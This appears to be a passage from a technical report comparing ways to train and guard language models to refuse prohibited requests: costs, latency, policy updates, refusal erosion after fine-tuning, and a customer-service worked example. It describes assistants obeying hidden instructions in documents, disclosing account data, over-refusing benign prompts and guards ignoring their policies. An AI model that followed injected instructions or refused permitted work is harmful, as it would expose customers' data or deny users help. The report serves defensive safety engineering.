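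### Waiting time and memory

Compute is a poor guide to how long the user waits, because a model can process many tokens at once but has to generate them one at a time. If the generator produces 50 tokens a second, the 1,000-token answer takes 20 seconds. A system that checks only the finished answer has to hide it until then. If it checks every 50 tokens, it can show each piece after about a second, plus the time for the check. Best-of-16 can generate its answers in parallel on enough hardware, but the user sees nothing until the slowest one finishes and the critic has scored them all.

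An agent usually has to wait for a verdict on each tool call. If a check takes half a second, checking 100 tool calls adds 50 seconds to the job. Long histories also reduce the number of checks one GPU can handle. In *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, an 8-billion-parameter annotator on one H100 handled about 627 short prompts a minute, but only 61 to 109 prompts of 7,000 tokens. At the slower rates, a service with 1,000 tool calls a minute would need between 10 and 17 of these GPUs for checking. A guard that writes only one word per verdict might need fewer.

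At 2 bytes per parameter, the 70B generator's weights need 140 GB of memory and the 8B checker's need another 16 GB. Caching takes more memory for every answer in progress. A trained generator doesn't need the checker's memory at run time, but training it takes more memory. DPO's reference model needs another 140 GB here. PPO usually adds a reward model and a value model, which predicts future rewards.

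### Keeping the checker and the policy in step

A separate checker makes it easy to tighten a policy, because the generator doesn't need retraining. Loosening the policy is harder if the generator has learned the old rule, because a checker can't make it answer requests it has learned to refuse.

Suppose the policy changes to allow general explanations of how bank scams work. In supervised fine-tuning, demonstrations that refuse to give these explanations are now wrong. In preference tuning, the preferred and rejected responses in some pairs need to be swapped. For a process reward model trained on twenty-step answers, someone has to review each step that discusses scams. If the developer had recorded which policy clause each label depends on, they would need to review only the affected examples.

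A developer who switches to a new generator has to repeat SFT or preference tuning on it and retrain any probes that read internal states. The developer can keep a guard that reads text after retesting its threshold. Step labels made by sampling may not transfer well, since *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) notes that they are noisy and depend heavily on the model that wrote the completions.

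The table below takes its training ratios from Li's mathematics tests and its run-time figures from the worked example.

| Method | Preparation | Training | Extra parts at run time | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on refusals | One good answer per prompt, including helpful ones | Cheapest | None | Revise examples and retrain the generator |
| DPO | Two answers and one comparison per prompt | 9% to 40% more than SFT, plus a reference model | None | Reverse or replace outdated pairs and retrain the generator |
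| Reinforcement learning with a reward model | Prompts, plus pairs or labels for the reward model | About 12 times SFT, plus the reward model | None | Retrain the reward model, then the generator |
| Critic on finished answers | Pairs, plus labelled answers to set a threshold | One smaller model | Critic: 11% more compute, or 18 times as much in total with best-of-16 | Retrain the critic and reset its threshold |
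| Process reward model or guard on each step | Up to 20 labels per twenty-step answer | One smaller model | Step checker: 11% more with caching, 120% without | Relabel affected steps, retrain and reset the threshold |
| Step labels used only in training | The same step labels, or automatic scoring during training | Generator training plus annotation | None | Relabel affected steps and retrain the generator |

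## Which method fits which failure

A method's cost matters only if the method addresses the system's failure. The table lists seven failures, using a phone company's customer-service assistant as the example. Under its policy, the assistant may discuss an account with the account holder but may not disclose account data to anyone else.

| Failure | Example | Method designed for it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
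| Plain prohibited request | "What is Maria Lopez's home address?" | SFT on refusals and helpful answers | Strong |
| The same request in an unfamiliar form | The same question inside a role play, or in romanised Arabic | Preference tuning, or a guard trained on disguised requests | Moderate, and varies by model |
| Permitted request that resembles a prohibited one | "What home address do you have for me?" | Pairs that prefer the helpful answer, or training on reasons for refusing | Mixed |
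| Violation late in an answer | A long reply about a lost parcel ends with a neighbour's address | Step scores, or a guard that reads the answer as it appears | Moderate for stopping an answer, weak for searching for a safer one |
| Harmful action inside a legitimate task | While emailing a bill, the assistant obeys hidden text and copies in a stranger | A guard that checks each tool call | Moderate, mostly from simulations |
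| Policy changed after training | The company stops letting the assistant read out previous addresses | A guard that reads the current policy | Moderate for simple rules, weak for complex ones |
| Refusal lost through later training | After fine-tuning on phone plans, the assistant gives out Maria's address | Safety data in later training, or a separate guard | Strong that the loss happens, weak on how to prevent it |

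### Failures in what the assistant writes

Plain requests are the easiest case. After SFT on a mixture of refusals and helpful answers, all five Arabic-capable models refused about 90% or more of harmful prompts. Other methods can do this too, but SFT needs few resources, which is a good reason to start with it.

Success on plain requests is weak evidence of success on disguised ones. Zbib and colleagues found that the same SFT only partly improved results on romanised Arabic. Preference tuning can generalise much better, but not reliably. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, DPO prevented nearly all of LLaMA-7B's violations on one unfamiliar test, but far fewer of Qwen2's. Anthropic's classifiers, which were trained on disguised requests, have withstood far more human attacks than any of these models. However, Anthropic ran those tests itself, and they covered only a few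 subjects.

The evidence conflicts on whether DPO reduces refusals of permitted requests that resemble harmful ones. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) reports that a model trained with SFT to refuse harmful requests in Hausa, a West African language, also refused 40.5% of benign prompts. Adding DPO cut that rate to 11.0%, and the model still refused every harmful prompt, although its refusals became less fluent. But DPO raised Llama's benign refusal rate in the Arabic experiments, so a developer can't assume it will help.

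Changing what the refusal examples contain may be a more dependable way to reduce over-refusal. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Llama-3.1-8B refused 52% of XSTest's safe prompts after training on 256 bare refusals, and 76% after training on 1,024. When trained only on the reasons for refusing, it refused 25% to 29% at every training-set size. It also let through slightly more harmful requests, 1% to 6% on two test sets, compared with 0% to 3% after training on bare refusals.

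When a violation comes late in an answer, the system needs a check that runs before the user sees the offending sentence. Anthropic's classifiers do this in production. The search that Qiu and colleagues tested is weaker evidence for this approach because it produced only very short answers. STAIR and ARMOR show that step scores can also cover unsafe reasoning before the answer.

Blocking harmful actions requires a guard that checks each tool call before it runs. Zheng and colleagues' guard prevented most misses in simulations with injected instructions, but the guard in *OSGuard* hardly helped when an agent carried out a harmless request in a harmful way.

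### When the policy changes

Suppose the phone company decides that the assistant may no longer read out a customer's previous addresses. A generator trained on the old rule needs retraining on corrected examples. A conventional guard also needs retraining, because it isn't given the policy and can learn the rule only from what the examples labelled unsafe have in common.

OpenAI has released two guard models, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the developer supplies a written policy and the text to classify, and the model reasons about how the rules apply before giving a verdict. The developer can change a rule by editing the policy. OpenAI first built an internal version, using reinforcement learning that rewarded verdicts matching those of human experts. OpenAI often launches a new model with strict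 rules and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks in real use.

A guard model can misapply a policy even when the policy is in its prompt. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the guards received several policies at once, and a case counted as correct only if the verdict was right under all of them. The larger guard was correct 46.3% of the time and the smaller one 43.6%, compared with about 32% for the models they were built from. OpenAI's internal version reached 52.2%. On an older moderation test, both public guards had an F1 score of 82.9%.

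OpenAI also reports that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate than a guard that reasons about a policy, and that this reasoning is slow and takes a lot of compute. In some launches, safety reasoning has used up to 16% of OpenAI's total compute. OpenAI therefore runs a fast classifier first in some areas, as it does with Astra. A developer could use a policy-reading guard while a rule is new, then train a dedicated classifier once the rule has settled and there are enough labelled cases.

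Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, tested how well guards handle increasingly complex policies. They wrote three policies for each of 1,000 conversations. The first had about 16 separate rules. The second added exceptions and conditions that let one rule change the effect of another. The third expressed a similar structure in invented terms, so that a model couldn't rely on what it had already learned about safety. A model had to name every broken rule and no others.

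| Model and method | Separate rules | With exceptions | Invented terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |

The guards may be better at blocking than these scores make them look. If a guard judged each of 16 rules correctly 94% of the time, with independent errors, it would get all 16 right only 37% of the time. But to block an answer, it only needs to know whether the answer breaks any rule. Some apparent errors may also be errors in the labels, which came from a vote among language models. Human experts agreed with the labels over 90% of the time on a sample.

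The drop from 38.6% to 2.0% is still a serious reason for caution with long policies that contain exceptions. Asking about one rule at a time recovered most of the loss, but it requires 16 to 33 calls per conversation instead of one. The researchers also organised the relevant policy text for each question in advance, and a developer would have to do the same. A common mistake was applying an exception because a phrase in the conversation resembled its wording, even though the rest of the conversation showed that it didn't apply.

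A correct verdict doesn't show that the guard used the policy. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, removed only the rules that an unsafe example broke, which made the example permissible. DynaGuard-8B, a guard trained to read policies, changed its verdict to safe in just 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a smaller general-purpose model, did so in 64%, or 82% when it reasoned first. Merely reordering the rules lowered DynaGuard's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%. It seems to have learned which content is usually unsafe and to have relied on that whatever the policy allowed. (The researchers were developing a competing guard, but anyone with a policy-reading guard can repeat this test.)

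*PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) describes the same weakness in guards for images. *SingGuard* (2026) addresses it by training on the same content under several versions of a policy, with a new label for each. An example may be unsafe under one version and safe under another, so the guard can't fit the labels by judging the content alone.

*BabelSafe* (2026) offers some evidence that a guard can learn new rules without forgetting old ones. Its guard had an F1 score of 0.97 on one set of user requests, both for its original rules and for rules added later. But the guard went through a second stage of training for the later rules, so the result doesn't show that editing the policy is enough. The guard also missed about half of the violating responses under both sets of rules.

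None of these tests includes a generator retrained on the changed policy, so they don't show which approach makes fewer mistakes. The guard is quicker to update and is the better first choice for a single new prohibition. But if the company relaxes a rule, the generator may need retraining anyway.

### Refusal lost through later training

A developer can accidentally undo some of a model's refusal training by later fine-tuning it on harmless data. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) notes that as few as 100 harmless examples can sharply raise a model's miss rate if none of them shows a refusal. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), fine-tuning on school mathematics weakened the safety of two models, though less than fine-tuning on harmful data did.

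In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) examined whether the text used at the end of pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, affects how much refusal the model later loses. They started with OLMo-2-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model, partly trained on about 49 billion tokens. They then trained one copy on 500 million tokens of ordinary web text and another on the same amount of safety text, which contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts.

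Both copies then had the same SFT, which included refusals, and afterwards refused 89.5% and 88.2% of harmful requests. A developer who tested them at this point would have had no reason to prefer the one trained on safety text. Further training that had nothing to do with safety then separated them:

| Further training | Refusal lost, web text last | Refusal lost, safety text last |
|---|---|---|
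| DPO on general preferences | 32.2 points | 24.0 points |
| Reinforcement learning on greatest common divisors | 16.9 points | 6.1 points |
| Reinforcement learning on arithmetic puzzles | 18.2 points | 10.5 points |

Both copies learned the two arithmetic tasks equally well, so the safety copy didn't keep its refusals by learning less. Timing also mattered in another experiment, where two copies were trained on the same safety text and web text in opposite orders. After DPO, the refusal rate on XSTest's unsafe prompts fell by 34.8 points in the copy trained on the safety text last and by 50.7 points in the copy trained on it first.

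The type of text also mattered. Documents about how AI models should behave contained more explicit refusal language than the safety text, but they gave no consistent protection. The models probably learned more from the safety text than a stock phrase, though Lu and colleagues didn't identify the mechanism.

Most developers can't use this result directly. The benefit shrank from 9.1 points at 49 billion tokens of prior training to 3.0 at 504 billion and about 0.5 at 4 trillion. A separate test suggests that the benefit depends on the safety text's share of all training. Keeping that share at 1% of 4 trillion tokens would take 40 billion tokens, about 180 times as much distinct safety text as the researchers had.

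The safety copy also refused more benign prompts, and a harmful-content classifier found at most a weak difference between the two copies. Harmless answers must therefore have replaced some of the lost refusals. The experiment is strong evidence that general preference tuning can erode refusal, but weaker evidence about how much violating output results.

A more practical remedy is to include refusals in the later training. Lu and colleagues didn't test this, and the DPO results on the Arabic-capable models show that it isn't guaranteed to work. *RefusalGuard* instead restricts how fine-tuning can change the internal features involved in refusal, and it preserved safety much better than ordinary fine-tuning on the mathematics data. Changes to the generator's parameters don't affect a separate guard that reads text, so the guard is a useful backup whichever remedy the developer chooses.

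### Choosing methods for a customer-service assistant

The phone company's assistant can look up accounts, send emails and issue refunds. Suppose reviewers find 60 disclosures in a month of logs (all the numbers in this example are invented):

- In 31, the assistant opened an account that didn't belong to the signed-in customer.
- In 14, it emailed account data to an address that wasn't on the account.
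- In 11, its answer revealed something the customer wasn't entitled to know, such as an ex-partner's new address on a joint account.
- In four, it followed instructions hidden in an uploaded document.

The developer builds a test of 500 harmful cases, drawn from these failures and variations on them, and 2,000 permitted requests, many of which resemble the harmful cases. The targets are at most five misses (1%) and 40 refusals of permitted requests (2%).

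Ordinary code comes first for rules that must never be broken, because a model with a nonzero miss rate cannot guarantee compliance. The lookup tool can take the account number from the login session, so nothing the model writes can open another account. The email tool can send account data only to the verified address. Code can also cap refunds, require an identity check before certain actions, and remove passwords and full card numbers from records before the model reads them. These rules depend on exact facts that the software already has, so a language model would only add errors.

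Access rules also belong in code because breaches of authorisation or privacy were among StepGuard's most common misses. But it is hard to write code that checks whether a sentence about a joint account reveals too much about the other holder, so the remaining failures need a model's judgement.

The developer then adds one method at a time and runs the whole test after each addition. The developer keeps a change only if it moves the system towards a target without raising refusals of benign requests above their limit.

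| Change | Misses in 500 | Benign refusals in 2,000 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 150 | 20 | |
| Code limits on tools | 45 | 22 | Keep |
| SFT on refusals and ordinary helpful answers | 22 | 64 | Undo: too many benign refusals |
| SFT with permitted lookalikes added | 24 | 34 | Keep |
| DPO | 25 | 33 | Undo: no clear change |
| Guard that reads the disclosure rule and checks each answer | 9 | 37 | Keep |
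| Guard on each tool call | 4 | 39 | Keep: both targets met |

*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a small Brazilian Portuguese model, describes three attempts at DPO that failed to stop the model from complying with harmful requests. In one of them, the model learned to rank the training pairs almost perfectly, but its answers didn't change. That run might have looked like a success during training, so the developer has to judge each method by what the assistant writes and does.

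The answer guard in this example checks one short rule, a task it suits better than checking a long policy full of exceptions. For blocked tool calls, the developer can use the procedure that Naik and colleagues tested on scenarios that included 118 from customer service. Their system gave the agent corrective feedback and let it retry. If the agent used up its retries, the system blocked the call permanently and sent a person the full history. These checks outperformed safety instructions in the agent's prompt by 2.8 to 7.7 points across six models, though they mainly targeted ordinary mistakes.

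Four misses in 500 cases meet the target, but the true miss rate could still be about 2%. To show with 95% confidence that it is below 1%, the developer would need about 300 cases with no misses. Those cases should be new, since the developer has already used the first 500 to decide which methods to keep. The developer also needs to rerun the same two tests whenever someone edits the policy, fine-tunes the generator or gives the assistant another tool.
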